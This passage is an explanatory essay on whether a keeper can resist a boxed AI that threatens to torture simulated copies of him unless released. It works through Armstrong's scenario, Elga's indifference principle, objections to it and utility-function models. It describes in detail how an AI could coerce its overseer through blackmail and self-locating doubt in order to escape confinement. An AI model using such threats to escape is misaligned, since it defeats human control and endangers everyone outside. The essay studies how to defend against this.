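# Can an agent defeat a boxed AI's threat by not caring about simulations?

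## What does the boxed AI threaten, and why does it seem to work?

An AI box is a proposed way to control a dangerous artificial intelligence. The AI's builders run it on a computer whose only connection to the outside world is a single channel, usually a text terminal, through which it can talk to a human keeper. Unless the keeper lets it out, the AI can only think and type.

That makes the keeper the weak point. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, built a thought experiment on this. Vice's *How a Superintelligent AI Could Convince You That You're a Simulation* presents it as the question of whether you could talk by text with a superintelligent AI for five hours without it manipulating you into opening the box. Yudkowsky thinks the AI would find something that worked, whether careful argument, threats, trickery or friendship. He has played the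 AI in text conversations with sceptics, and at least two let him out.

Most of the tactics a boxed AI might try are psychological, but one threat poses a problem in decision theory, the study of how an agent's beliefs and values should combine into a choice. The AI tells its keeper that it is running simulated copies of him, that it will torture every copy who refuses to release it, and that he may be one of those copies. Releasing the AI could be disastrous for the world, but refusing could get him tortured.

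One proposed defence is for the keeper to stop caring about what happens in simulations. The AI then seems to have nothing left to threaten him with, though it is less clear than it looks that this works. The keeper might instead precommit, binding himself to a fixed response before anyone threatens him. Or he might follow updateless decision theory, choosing the policy that was best as judged before he had any evidence about his situation, and then sticking to it.

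### Dave at the terminal

Stuart Armstrong posted the scenario online in February 2010. In it, the AI's keeper, Dave, has turned down its appeals and is about to leave. The AI then makes one last argument, in three steps.

The AI first threatens people other than Dave. If he does not let it out, it will create several million perfect, conscious copies of him inside itself and torture each for a thousand subjective years (years as the copy experiences them, however little time passes in the room).

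The AI then changes the terms. It will start every copy in exactly the situation Dave was in five minutes ago and replay his experiences from that point on. Each copy will hear the same threat and face the same choice, and the AI will torture only the copies that decide not to release it.

Finally it asks Dave how certain he is that he is outside the box.

The middle step matters most because it gives Dave a reason to wonder whether he is a copy. Until then, the AI had not claimed that any copy's experience would match his. Now he can't settle the question by looking around the room or remembering how he walked in, since every copy has the same view and the same memory. Whether a copy is tortured also now depends on what that copy does, rather than on what the man in the real room does, so a listener who is a copy can save himself by giving in.

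The AI says it *will* create copies if Dave refuses, but the future tense does not prove that he is the original. Dave might reason that he has not refused yet, so there are no copies and he must be the original. A copy made later, with Dave's experiences replayed to him, would hear the same sentence and draw the same conclusion, and he would be wrong.

In Armstrong's wording, the AI never makes any copies if the original gives in, so, oddly, the number of people in Dave's position depends on the original's answer. Versions in which the copies already exist are easier to reason about.

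### Hostages and identity

Two different threats are at work here, and they pull on different motives.

The *hostage threat* relies on Dave's concern for others. Like a kidnapper, the AI threatens to hurt simulated people he may care about unless he complies. This can work even if Dave is certain who he is. He can ignore the threat if he doesn't care about simulated people or doesn't believe they feel anything.

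The *identity threat* works by making Dave afraid for himself. It requires no sympathy for the copies, only that he dislikes pain and cannot rule out being one of them. His preference is indexical, meaning that it concerns what happens to *me*, whoever and wherever I turn out to be, rather than what happens to a particular man named Dave.

*Superintelligence 12* (Grace, 2014), a reading-group summary of part of Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence*, covers "mind crime", the mistreatment of morally relevant beings inside an AI's own computations. Its list of reasons an AI might simulate such beings has separate entries for blackmail and for creating indexical uncertainty in outside creatures, which means making them unsure who or where they are. The list comes without an argument, but the division seems right, because an AI could do either without the other. It could take simulated hostages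 who resemble nobody on Earth, which would give the keeper no reason to doubt who or where he is. It could also frighten a keeper who doesn't care what happens to his copies, by making him unsure whether he is one.

Scott Alexander shows the second possibility in a short dialogue on his blog Slate Star Codex, where he credits the idea to Armstrong and names it "simulation capture". The AI says it is simulating a million conscious copies of its keeper and will torture them unless he opens the box. The keeper says he doesn't really care about copies of himself, which fully answers a hostage threat. But the AI replies that it did all this five minutes ago and that a million simulated keepers and one real one are hearing the message now. It then asks him how likely he is to be the real one. Not caring about his copies doesn't answer this, because he may be one of the simulated keepers under threat.

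If the keeper is equally likely to be in any of the million and one positions, the probability that he is the original is about 0.0001 per cent. Alexander concludes that all of the keepers will probably want to do what the AI asks, including the original, who is the only one able to open the box. Nothing the AI does inside its simulations can harm him, but because he reasons from the same evidence as the copies, the AI can lead him to the conclusion that would be prudent for a copy.

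The step from "a million and one people are in this position" to "each is equally likely to be me" needs an argument. Elga gives one in *Defeating Dr. Evil with self-locating belief* (2004). His example is a villain who does not care what happens to duplicates of himself and who learns that his enemies hold one.

Alexander also offers a more metaphysical account of why the threat works. He suggests that if consciousness is a mathematical object, two copies of the same consciousness may actually be one stream of experience running on several physical substrates at once. On this account, the AI first makes the keeper's consciousness run in both the real world and a million simulations. It then makes the simulated versions slightly different, and 99.9999 per cent of him ends up in the simulations.

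Readers objected to this in the comments. One asked whether a person on Earth would become half as conscious the moment someone assembled a perfect replica on the Moon. Another pointed out that you could punch a billion copies of him in the face and he would never have a bloody lip. These objections are fair against the single-stream theory, which is speculative, as Alexander more or less admits, but they are much weaker against the plain version of the threat. The man who is sure his lip will stay intact is assuming that he is the original, and each copy would be just as sure before being punched. The identity threat requires only that he cannot rule out being a copy, so it doesn't depend on a theory that the original *is* his copies.

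The retelling in Vice has no hostages, so the keeper is not asked to pity anyone. The AI has made a trillion simulated beings, who have memories of a life and do not suspect that they are simulated. Those who open the box will enjoy endless euphoria, and those who do not will suffer endless torment. The simulated beings need not be copies of the keeper, as long as nothing in his experience shows that he is not one of them. The bribe raises the stakes without changing the structure of the threat. The only defence Vice mentions is a policy of rigorously ignoring certain kinds of blackmail. This is a different defence from not caring about simulations, and an agent could adopt either without the other.

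### What the AI attacks and what the keeper can change

A few standard concepts show where each defence applies. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* introduces them with the example of a walker deciding whether to take an umbrella.

The walker thinks rain is more likely than not, and gives it a *credence*, or degree of belief, of 0.6. He also has a *utility function*, an assignment of numbers to outcomes that represents how much he prefers each. Getting wet is worth 0 to him, staying dry while lugging an umbrella is worth 5, and staying dry with his hands free is worth 10. The *expected utility* of an act is the average of the utilities it might lead to, each weighted by its probability. Taking the umbrella gives 5 whatever the weather. Leaving it at home gives

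0.6 × 0 + 0.4 × 10 = 4,

so he should take it.

Now suppose the walker no longer minds getting wet. A wet walk with free hands is then worth 10 to him, the same as a dry one. Leaving the umbrella at home has an expected value of 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × 10 = 10, so he leaves it. He still thinks rain is 60% likely, but this no longer affects what he does.

Not caring about simulations is meant to defeat the threat by changing the keeper's desires while leaving his beliefs alone. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* describes Leonard Savage's version of the theory, in which an agent has beliefs about *states* of the world, which he cannot control, and desires about *outcomes*, which are what matters to him. Whether the keeper is the original or a copy is a matter of belief, specifically of *self-locating credence*, his degree of belief about who, where or when he is within a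 world. Torture and the release of the AI are matters of desire. When the AI asks Dave how certain he is that he is the original, it is trying to change his beliefs. If the defence succeeds, the keeper can concede that he is almost certainly a copy and still refuse to release the AI.

What exactly has to change? A function's *domain* is the set of things to which it assigns values, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* (2015) uses the word in this sense when it speaks of a utility function whose domain is a set of options. The defence uses it a little more loosely. Call the world that is not itself running as a simulation inside another *base reality*. Write a complete history of everything as a pair (b, s), where b is all that happens in base reality and s is all that happens inside simulations. An ordinary utility function U(b, s) may respond to both parts. Under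 *domain restriction* it satisfies

U(b, s) = U(b, s′) for every b, s and s′.

The function still gives every history a number, but differences inside simulations no longer change that number. The computer that runs a simulation and its electricity bill belong to b. What the simulated people go through belongs to s, including the hostages' pain and the keeper's own pain if he turns out to be a copy.

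Expected utility theory does not require an agent to care what happens to him if he is simulated. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that the theory does not require preferences to be selfish either, and that someone may prefer sacrificing his own life to letting his child die. But the theory does not settle whether a sane or decent person could have such values.

### A thousand keepers

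To keep the arithmetic simple, suppose there are 999 copies rather than millions, plus the original. All 1,000 already exist and are hearing the threat. Each either releases the AI or refuses, which includes switching the machine off. The table shows what one keeper's choice does, depending on whether he is the original or a copy.

| | He is the original | He is one of the 999 copies |
|---|---|---|
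| **He refuses** | No loss | He loses 10 by torture |
| **He releases the AI** | Base reality loses 5,000 | No loss, and the AI stays in its box |

If a simulated copy pulls the lever to release the AI, the AI spares him but stays boxed, because his lever is part of the simulation.

Only the ratio between these losses matters, because multiplying every utility by the same positive number, or adding the same constant to each, never changes which act is best. Here release is 500 times as bad as the torture of one copy. A real keeper might well think that freeing a hostile superintelligence is far worse than that, and if he thinks it bad enough, he will refuse without any unusual values. But the AI can respond by adding copies or lengthening the torture, so it is more useful to consider a case in which the threatened torture is worse than release. Here 999 tortures add up to a loss of 9,990,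 about twice the loss from release.

The table leaves out the connection between the keepers' choices. They are in the same situation with the same mind, so reasoning that persuades one presumably persuades them all. Decision theories disagree about whether a keeper should treat the other 999 choices as fixed and unrelated to his own, or choose as if he were choosing for everybody. This matters for the hostage threat in particular. The original's refusal does not cause any copy's torture, since each copy suffers for his own refusal, but if the original refuses, the copies almost certainly refuse too. The solution of the model therefore depends on whether that connection should count, as well as on the keeper's values.

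Three assumptions hold for now, all of them generous to the AI, and later sections relax them.

The scenario assumes that the AI is truthful, so the copies exist in the number it states. Armstrong asks readers to consider the case in which the keeper knows from the AI's design that it is trustworthy, and Elga likewise stipulates that the people threatening his villain never send false or misleading messages. Without this assumption, the keeper could easily doubt that a machine that has seen only a few lines of his typing could reconstruct his brain, or that it could get enough computing power to do so a thousand times.

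The copies are conscious, and their experiences match the original's. If the copies felt nothing, the threat would fail, because a keeper who noticed he was feeling anything could infer that he was the original.

The AI carries out the threat. Every copy who refuses suffers the full loss of 10, even though by then the torture gains the AI nothing and uses computing time it could spend on its next attempt. A copy suffers this loss even if the original reaches for the plug immediately, because a simulation can run much faster than real time, and the copy's thousand years may be over before the AI is unplugged.

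## Can you tell whether you are the original or a copy?

Dave can't tell whether he is a copy by looking around him, but he still has to judge how likely it is, and the force of the threat depends on his judgment. The best-known argument about how he should make it comes from Adam Elga's case of Dr. Evil.

### Dr. Evil's duplicate

Dr. Evil sits in an impregnable battlestation on the moon, ready to launch a bomb that will destroy the Earth. The Philosophy Defense Force sends him a message. The Force has made a duplicate of Dr. Evil, called Dup, and is keeping Dup in a replica of the battlestation, where his experiences match Dr. Evil's at every moment. Dup is reading the same message. If Dup goes through the motions of surrendering in the next ten minutes, the Force will treat him well. Otherwise it will torture him.

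In this case, the target of the identity threat is the villain, Dr. Evil. Nobody can reach the real Dr. Evil, and he doesn't care what happens to duplicates.

Elga thinks that once Dr. Evil has read the message, he should be exactly as confident that he is Dup as that he is Dr. Evil. His evil plans are not worth that much risk of torture to him, so he should surrender. Elga thinks this holds even if he had planned beforehand to ignore any such message and stay certain that he was Dr. Evil, accepting that Dup would be just as certain and wrong.

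Dr. Evil could reply that he remembers being Dr. Evil. Elga answers with a case from the philosopher Robert Stalnaker. O'Leary is locked in the trunk of his car overnight. He knows that he will wake briefly at 1:00 and again at 2:00, and that by 2:00 he will have forgotten the first waking. When he wakes at 1:00, he remembers no earlier waking, but that gives him no reason to think it is 1:00, since he would remember none at 2:00 either.

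Dr. Evil's memories of growing up as an evil mastermind are no better as evidence, because Dup has them too. He can still trust them as a record of what happened to Dr. Evil, while doubting that he is the man it happened to. This partial trust is odd but not unreasonable. Suppose you learned that you had just received a transplant of somebody else's childhood memories, including one of holding a teddy bear. You should then believe that someone once held the bear, and that it wasn't you.

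### The indifference principle

All this shows at most that Dr. Evil should be unsure. To argue that he should be equally confident that he is Dr. Evil and that he is Dup, Elga uses an idea from the philosopher David Lewis. A possible world is a complete way for everything to be, but someone could know exactly which possible world he was in and still not know which person in it he was. A *centred world* adds the missing information. It is a triple (w, i, t) of a possible world w, an individual i in it and a time t, and it represents the situation of being that individual at that time in that world. After reading the message, Dr. Evil divides his credence between two centred worlds with the same w, one centred on Dr. Evil and one on Dup.

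Two centred worlds are *similar* if they belong to the same possible world and their predicaments feel exactly alike from the inside, including apparent memories. The *indifference principle* is that similar centred worlds deserve equal credence.

Without the same-world condition, you would have to think you were as likely to be a brain in a vat as to be living an ordinary life, if the brain's experiences felt like yours. Elga calls that absurd. A world in which you are a deluded brain is a different world from the one you believe you live in, and you can reasonably give it very little credence. The principle applies only when you accept that both predicaments occur in your own world. The philosopher Hartry Field used to tell of a maintenance man dusting brains in vats who notices that the program feeding them is labelled as the experience of a maintenance man dusting brains in vats. He does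 have reason to wonder whether he is one of those brains, and if very many of them are in states just like his, he should be confident that he is.

Dave therefore has to decide how likely it is that copies with his experiences exist, and how likely it is that he is one of them if they do. The indifference principle applies only to the second question. If there are 999 copies and one original, it implies that his credence in being the original should be 0.001.

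### A coin toss and a coma

Elga tries to prove the principle, starting with a case about a man named Al. Al knows that researchers will duplicate him while he sleeps, and that he and the duplicate will wake in states that neither could tell apart. How confident should he be, on waking, that he is Al?

The proof adds a coin toss, in a case called *Toss&Duplication*. While Al sleeps, the researchers toss a coin with a 10% chance of heads, and they duplicate him however it lands. Because the toss doesn't affect the duplication, it shouldn't affect how confident Al is that he is Al. But it creates four predicaments: heads and he is Al (HA), heads and he is the duplicate (HD), tails and he is Al (TA), and tails and he is the duplicate (TD). The premises below use P for the credences Al ought to have when he wakes.

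1. P(heads) = 0.1. Al knew the chance before he fell asleep, and waking up has told him nothing about the toss.
2. P(heads, given HA or TA) = 0.1. If he learns that he is Al, that tells him nothing about the toss either, since the duplication happens both ways.
3. P(heads, given HA or TD) = 0.1. Suppose he learns that either the coin landed heads and he is Al, or it landed tails and he is the duplicate. He should still give heads 10%.

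The rest is algebra. By the definition of conditional probability, premises 2 and 3 together give

P(HA) / [P(HA) + P(TA)] = P(HA) / [P(HA) + P(TD)].

The numerators are the same, so P(TA) must equal P(TD). They sum to 0.9, the probability of tails, so each is 0.45. If P(HA) / [P(HA) + 0.45] is 0.1, then P(HA) is 0.05. The probability of heads is 0.1, so P(HD) is also 0.05. Al's credence that he is Al is therefore P(HA) + P(TA) = 0.05 + 0.45 = 0.5.

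The argument also applies to an agent who is unsure about many other things, because he can compare any two similar predicaments by assuming he is in one of the two. For the 1,000 keepers, the two predicaments in every pair come out equally likely.

Elga admits that premise 3 is the controversial one and supports it with another case, *Coma*. The researchers toss the coin and duplicate Al as before, but wake only one of them. If the coin lands heads, they wake Al and put the duplicate into a coma, and if it lands tails, they do the reverse. Whoever wakes knows at once that either the coin landed heads and he is Al, or it landed tails and he is the duplicate. This is the information in premise 3, so his credence in heads should match the one in the premise. For anyone who doubts the match, Elga describes a version in which both men wake and the researchers put one into a coma five minutes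 later. Shortening the delay to thirty seconds, or to nothing, should not change the credence in heads of the man who stays awake.

Elga argues that Al should still think heads is 10% likely. Al knew the night before that somebody would wake up feeling just like this however the coin landed, so he has no new evidence about the coin.

The alternative does look strange. If the man who wakes trusts his memories of being Al, he will conclude with relief that the coin landed heads and that he has escaped the coma. But Al could have predicted that whoever woke would feel this relief, even though there was a 90% chance it would be the duplicate.

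### Objections to the principle

Azhar, Guth and Namjoo (2021), in *A Bayesian View on the Dr. Evil Scenario*, argue that the proof is circular. They accept premises 1 and 2 but reject the claim that the man who wakes in Coma has neither gained nor lost information about the toss. He has lost his certainty about who he is, and he has learned that his identity is tied to how the coin landed. If he leans at all towards thinking he is Al, he should lean the same way towards heads.

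Let *a* be Al's credence, in Toss&Duplication, that he is Al. Bayes' theorem then gives

P(heads, given HA or TD) = 0.1*a* / [0.1*a* + 0.9(1 − *a*)].

The answer is 0.1, as premise 3 requires, only if *a* is 0.5, so premise 3 is true only if Al already thinks he is equally likely to be either man. If *a* is 0.9, for example, the answer is 0.09 / (0.09 + 0.09) = 0.5. Putting the corrected value into Elga's algebra gives back the original value of *a*, whatever it was.

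This seems right about the derivation. A man who wakes 90% sure that he is Al, and therefore gives heads 50%, may be unreasonable, but he isn't contradicting himself. Azhar and colleagues report an email exchange in which Elga pointed out that one could accept premise 3 as a starting point without defending it, provided it had some appeal independent of the indifference principle. Elga thinks it has that appeal and they disagree, though both sides accept that intelligent people can differ over an undefended premise. The story of the misplaced relief gives the premise some independent appeal, but not enough to persuade someone who already leans against it.

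For Dave the dispute matters less than it might seem to. Azhar and colleagues still think that equal credence is a reasonable default when there is no reason to favour either possibility. They even agree that Dr. Evil should surrender, assuming that he fears torture more than he enjoys his plans. What they deny is that logic forces him to. (Elga is himself uneasy about the surrender, since each side could try to win by manufacturing more duplicates.)

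In *Should We Respond to Evil With Indifference?* (2005), Brian Weatherson objects to the principle itself as well as its proof, arguing that the principle confuses risk with uncertainty. A roulette player faces risk because she doesn't know where the ball will land but has good reason to give each of the 37 slots the same definite probability. Whether there will be a nuclear attack on an American city this century is uncertain, because we are in no position to give it a precise probability. Weatherson thinks someone who learns that he may be a duplicate is closer to the second situation, and that his ignorance gives him no grounds for assigning a probability of 0.5 to being the duplicate.

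To represent this, Weatherson describes an agent's beliefs with a set of probability functions instead of one, so a proposition can have a range of probabilities, say from 0.2 to 0.8. Al can then treat the two possibilities even-handedly by giving both the same range.

A betting story shows how this blocks the step through Coma. Mack chooses which of six horses to back by rolling a fair die. Jane knows his method but knows nothing about horses, so she gives a probability of 1/6 to the die having landed 2 and has no definite probability for horse 2 having won. Then she learns that Mack has won his bet. She now knows that the die landed 2 if and only if horse 2 won, so her credence about the die may become as vague as her credence about the horse. Al is in the same position when he wakes in Coma. The coin landed heads if and only if he is Al, so his definite 10% credence in heads can become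 as vague as his credence about who he is. He has no reason to raise or lower the figure, but Weatherson does not think this gives him a reason to keep it.

Weatherson also doubts whether people whose experiences feel alike must have the same evidence. On Timothy Williamson's theory, roughly, your evidence depends on what you know. Someone who knows that she has hands has evidence that she isn't a handless brain in a vat, even if the brain would feel just as sure that it had hands. The original Dave might then have evidence of being the original that no copy has. Weatherson doesn't claim that this refutes Elga, who would reject Williamson's theory. It is also hard to see how Dave could use this evidence, since a copy would think that he had it too, and the AI would torture the copy for acting on that belief.

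Another objection is more mathematical. Suppose Dr. Evil has made infinitely many duplicates of Morgan and numbered them all. If she thinks each serial number is equally likely to be hers, she must give each a probability of zero. These probabilities add up to zero, yet she is certain that one of the numbers is hers. This violates countable additivity, a standard rule that the probability that one of a numbered list of exclusive possibilities is true equals the sum of their separate probabilities.

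The indifference principle can run into trouble even when an infinite number of copies is only a remote possibility. In another of Weatherson's stories, Dr. Evil rolls a fair die and tortures Odysseus if it lands on six. Otherwise he lets Odysseus go, makes two duplicates of him and rolls again for the pair, doubling the size of the batch each time until a six comes up. Based on the die, the man listening to this has a 1 in 6 chance of torture. But if the six comes on the first roll, Dr. Evil tortures one Odysseus out of one, if on the second, two out of three, and if on the third, four out of seven. More than half are tortured whatever the total, so the indifference principle seems to put the listener's chance above 1 in 2. Someone who accepts the principle can avoid the conflict by denying that a probability which exceeds 1/2 on every possible total must exceed 1/2 overall. Weatherson thinks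 denying this is worse than giving up the principle, though he grants that he has no conclusive argument.

Neither puzzle arises for 1,000 keepers, because the AI has a finite computer and has stated a fixed number. The objection about risk and uncertainty does apply. If Weatherson is right, Dave can't calculate that he is 99.9% likely to be a copy, but he also can't conclude that he is probably the original, so the threat remains. Equal credence is a working assumption below, because Dave has no reason to favour one position over another.

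### Could the AI have copied Dave at all?

So far we have assumed that the copies exist. A real Dave would doubt that long before he started reasoning about centred worlds. Whether there are any copies is a question about which world he lives in, so he would have to judge it by ordinary evidence rather than by the indifference principle.

The AI may not have enough information to copy Dave, because it knows him only by what he has typed. *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues, 2025) discusses a language model trained on one person's diary. The model could convincingly imitate the diarist's style and opinions. But a diary contains far less information than is needed to determine the state of the writer's brain, so if someone asked about a childhood memory that the diary left out, the model would most likely invent one. Dave's typed messages contain even less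 information than a diary. Many different brains could have produced the same messages, and the AI couldn't work out which one did by intelligence alone.

Even if the AI's builders gave it a scan of his brain, no scan available today would be good enough to make a copy of him. To map the connections between neurons, researchers have to preserve a brain chemically after death and cut it into slices tens of nanometres thick. Zanichelli and colleagues report that the largest piece of human brain mapped this way is about one cubic millimetre, and people have fully corrected the maps of only 104 of its roughly 16,000 neurons. It is also hard to tell how the wiring behaves without recordings of activity, and nobody has yet recorded more than 90% of the neurons in any animal's brain at once with single-neuron resolution.

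A wiring map of a fruit fly's brain leaves out much of how the brain works. In March 2026 the start-up Eon Systems released a video of a virtual fly, built on a map of 139,255 neurons, that walks, cleans its head and feeds, and the press began to talk about uploading minds. Such a map gives the connections and the number of contacts between cells, but not the strength of the signals or how learning changes them, as the Russian science newspaper Троицкий вариант — Наука explains in *Можно ли запустить мозг по карте его связей?* (2026). A 2024 model from a group at Berkeley gave every neuron the same firing threshold and time constants because nobody can measure these for each cell.

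Dave's copies would have to match one particular living man, whose brain has around 86 billion neurons. The University of Warwick's *How close are we to building a digital copy of the human brain?* describes a 2026 review which concludes that this is limited by how much of a living brain anyone can measure and keep up to date, as well as by computing power. The Allen Institute's *How far are we from a human brain simulation* says human brain emulation is "likely a few decades away".

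A second reason for doubt is that the AI may not have enough computing power to run the copies. Researchers have run simulations approaching the scale of a human brain on large clusters of graphics processors, but only with heavily simplified neurons. The main hardware limits are memory and the speed at which processors can exchange data. Zanichelli and colleagues estimate that simulating even a mouse brain would take one to two terabytes of memory, while the most they mention for a single processor is 288 gigabytes. The AI would have to simulate 999 human brains, and it would have to run them far faster than real time to finish torturing them before anyone could unplug it.

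These are good reasons for Dave to think that no copies of him exist, but they don't make it certain. They are based on the progress of human engineers, and the AI is, by hypothesis, a much better engineer. Nobody knows which biological details a faithful emulation needs, so a less demanding method may exist. Dave may also be wrong about what data the AI has seen.

An inaccurate copy might also be enough. A simulated keeper can't compare himself with the original, so he could be a poor likeness without ever finding out. If the AI had given him an invented childhood, he would remember it as his own. Elga excludes this possibility by assuming that Dr. Evil is confident nobody can fabricate memories from scratch. Without that assumption, Dave's practical objections become weaker, because everything he believes about terminals, brain scans and processors comes from memories that might also be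 invented. But the hypothesis is then much like an ordinary sceptical one, on which most of his beliefs about the world are false, and he can reasonably give such hypotheses little credence.

### Copies that do not exist yet

Centred worlds also explain why Dave shouldn't be reassured if the AI says it will make the copies later. A centre includes a time as well as a person. If the AI makes its copies in ten minutes and replays Dave's recent experiences to them, the history of the world contains his present experience 1,000 times, once now and 999 times later. No copies exist at the earlier time, but Dave would be wrong to conclude from this that he is at the earlier time. O'Leary makes the same mistake if he argues that it must be 1:00 because he has not woken before.

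In Armstrong's wording, the AI makes copies only if the original refuses, so Dave's credence that he is the original should also depend on what he expects himself to do. If he is certain that he will give in, there will never be any copies, so he must be the original and his lever would really free the AI. That is a reason to refuse. If he is certain that he will refuse, the copies will exist and he is almost certainly one of them, which is a reason to give in.

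### A 1% chance that the copies exist

Suppose all these doubts together leave Dave with a credence of 1% that the 999 copies exist. If they do, he has a 99.9% chance of being one, so his credence that he is a copy is

0.01 × 0.999 = 0.00999,

or just under 1%. In the table of the thousand keepers, a copy who refuses loses 10 and an original who releases the AI loses 5,000. Dave's expected loss from refusing is 0.00999 × 10, or about 0.1. His expected loss from releasing the AI is 0.99001 × 5,000, or about 4,950. He should refuse, and it isn't close. Had he been certain that the copies existed, refusing would have cost him 9.99 in expectation and releasing the AI only 5.

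That calculation assumes that 1% is Dave's credence after he has counted all his evidence. Some philosophers would also have him apply the self-indication assumption, a rule that favours worlds in proportion to the number of people in his position. Elga's proof doesn't settle whether this rule is right, because Toss&Duplication has two people in it however the coin lands. If 1% was Dave's credence before he applied the rule, the world with copies gets a weight of 0.01 × 1,000 = 10, and the world without them gets 0.99 × 1 = 0.99. His credence that he is a copy then rises to 9.99 / 10.99, or about 91%. He should still refuse, because refusing has an expected loss of about 9, while releasing the AI has an expected loss of about 455.

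The two calculations differ in whether the AI gains by claiming more copies. If Dave doesn't use the self-indication assumption and sticks to his 1%, extra copies don't help the AI, because his credence that he is a copy can't rise above 1%. If he does use it, anything over 50,000 copies makes release the better choice, and Armstrong's AI threatens to make several million. In both cases the AI can also threaten something worse. If Dave's credence stays just under 1%, the AI would need to threaten a torture about 50,000 times as bad as the one in the table. Doubt about the copies therefore means the AI must make a larger threat, but it doesn't limit how large the threat can be, at least for a keeper whose utility function counts a copy's pain as a loss.

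## Does leaving simulations out of your utility function block the threat?

People can mean several things when they say they don't care about simulations, and under some of those meanings the keeper should still release the AI. The hope is that if his utility function gives no weight to what happens in simulations, his decision shouldn't change however many copies the AI adds or however long it makes the torture last.

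### Leaving a gap or filling it

Taken literally, restricting a utility function to base reality leaves it undefined for anything that happens to a copy. This doesn't protect the keeper. In the model with one original and 999 copies, he is 99.9% likely to be a copy, so 99.9% of the weight in his expected utility falls on outcomes with no assigned utility. He can't calculate the expected utility of refusing or of releasing the AI, so he can't use expected utility theory to choose between them.

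The problem is that the agent's preferences violate *completeness*, the axiom that, for any two options, an agent either prefers one or is indifferent between them. Being indifferent between two options is different from being unable to compare them, and adding a small bonus to one option can show which is the case. If a keeper is indifferent between a simulation that contains torture and one that doesn't, adding a penny in base reality to either option makes him prefer that option. If he can't compare the two, he may still be unable to compare them after the penny is added.

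Domain restriction fills the gap in the utility function with a constant, so every complete history has a utility and the keeper can compare any two. He will also take the penny even if it comes with the torture, which shows how extreme these values are.

### Five keepers

The table gives the expected losses for five utility functions. As before, a copy who refuses loses 10, and base reality loses 5,000 if the original releases the AI. Each keeper assigns a probability of 0.001 to being the original and treats the other 999 keepers' choices as fixed.

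| What counts for the keeper | Expected loss if he refuses | Expected loss if he releases the AI | What he should do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone, simulated or not | 9.99 | 5 | Release |
| Only base reality, wherever he is | 0 | 5 | Refuse |
| Only his own experience | 9.99 | 5 | Release |
| Only the world around him | 9.99 | 5 | Release |
| Everyone, but simulated losses count for a thousandth | 0.00999 | 5 | Refuse |

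If everyone counts, the expected losses are 0.999 × 10 = 9.99 for refusing and 0.001 × 5,000 = 5 for releasing the AI, so the keeper should release it. Treating all 1,000 choices as a single choice would multiply both figures by 1,000, which would not change the answer.

Domain restriction, which means counting only what happens in base reality, blocks the threat in this model. The torture of a copy counts for 0, but base reality still loses 5,000 if the original releases the AI, so the keeper should refuse.

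For a keeper who values only his own experience, the calculation needs an extra assumption about how much a freed AI would harm him personally, because he might not mind what it did to everybody else. If release would lower the original keeper's own utility by 5,000, the calculation is the same as when everyone counts, and he should release the AI. If a freed AI would harm him less than that, he has even less reason to refuse.

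### Why Dr. Evil still has to surrender

Elga's Dr. Evil is like a selfish keeper. He doesn't care about his duplicates because they are other people, but that gives him no reason to disregard torture that he himself might suffer.

Formally, this falls short of domain restriction because a selfish utility function needs three inputs, U(b, s, *i*), where b is base reality, s is the simulations, and *i* is the person the keeper turns out to be. The first two aren't enough because when several people have the same experiences, even a complete history of base reality and every simulation doesn't include which of them he is, so it doesn't settle how well things go for him. Dr. Evil's utility ignores Dup's pain when *i* is Dr. Evil and depends almost entirely on it when *i* is Dup. Domain restriction would protect him only if his utility stayed the same whatever the values of both s and *i*.

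Because Dr. Evil is selfish, his decision could also depend on which side creates more duplicates of him. He could prepare for the message by installing hundreds of brains in vats in his battlestation, each with experiences like his, and arranging for each to be tortured if it ever surrenders. He would then probably be one of those brains, so he should hold out. His enemies could respond with thousands of brains of their own, and he could respond with millions. Elga calls this a "brain race" and dislikes the thought that the fate of the Earth might depend on one.

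The same thing could happen to the 1,000 keepers. Suppose the keeper's colleagues run 500 copies of him on another computer and will inflict a loss of 10 on each copy that releases the AI. Across all 1,500 positions, refusing now loses 999 × 10 = 9,990, while releasing loses 5,000 + 500 × 10 = 10,000. A selfish keeper should refuse, but only until the AI makes two more copies. A keeper who values only base reality can ignore both sides' copies, which add nothing to his totals apart from what the computers cost to run.

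### "My world" and base reality

An unselfish keeper might still give in. Suppose he cares about the world around him, including his street, his colleagues and the people he will see tomorrow. That world is base reality if he is the original, but if he is a copy, it is the simulated world he lives in, and he is part of it.

Identical copies can have different preferences, provided that they express those preferences with pronouns. *Anthropic decision theory for self-locating beliefs* (Armstrong, 2011) gives the example of two nationalists who both believe in "my country right or wrong". If they live in different countries, they want different things, even though they state their belief in the same words. If each replaced "my" with the name of his country, they would no longer seem to agree.

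"I want my world to be safe" is a preference of this kind. A copy who holds it has no particular reason to protect the world outside the computer, which he has never seen. If he refuses, somebody in his world is tortured, but if he pulls the lever, the AI says the simulation ends and nobody suffers. He should therefore release the AI, and so should the original, who can't tell whether his world is the one outside.

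The answer depends on what happens to the copy's world after he pulls the lever. If the AI kept the simulation going and let the same disaster unfold in it, the keeper's world would lose 5,000 wherever he was, and he should refuse to release the AI. The AI therefore has a reason to promise to end the simulation without that disaster. If a keeper thinks ending a world is itself a disaster for it, that gives him a reason to refuse only if the AI would keep the simulated world running after he refused.

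A keeper can find out which values he has by imagining that he learns for certain he is a copy. If he would still want the people outside to be safe, even if that meant sacrificing everyone he could ever meet, he cares about base reality. If his loyalty would shift to the simulated people around him, he cares about whatever world he is in, and the AI can use that to threaten him.

Armstrong also distinguishes several kinds of agent by what they want for their copies. A *non-indexical* agent is devoted to one cause, such as making paperclips or increasing shareholder value, and her own life and pleasure are entirely secondary to it. An altruistic agent wants to maximise either the total or the average wellbeing of everyone, herself included. Both kinds agree with their copies about which outcomes are best. Selfish agents don't, since each wants everything for herself. (Armstrong adds that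 selfishness isn't clearly defined, and that a "psychological" and a "physical" version of it lead to different decisions.)

Domain restriction works only if the keeper's cause is the same wherever he is and nothing that happens inside a simulation counts towards it. Agreeing with his copies isn't enough to defeat the threat. An altruistic keeper and his 999 copies all care about everyone's suffering, so they all agree to release the AI.

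### Counting simulations for less

Giving simulated people no weight is hard to accept, so a keeper might prefer to give them a little. Let *r* be a *simulation discount*, a number between 0 and 1 by which he multiplies every loss inside a simulation. If *r* is 1, everyone counts equally, and if *r* is 0, the discount is the same as domain restriction.

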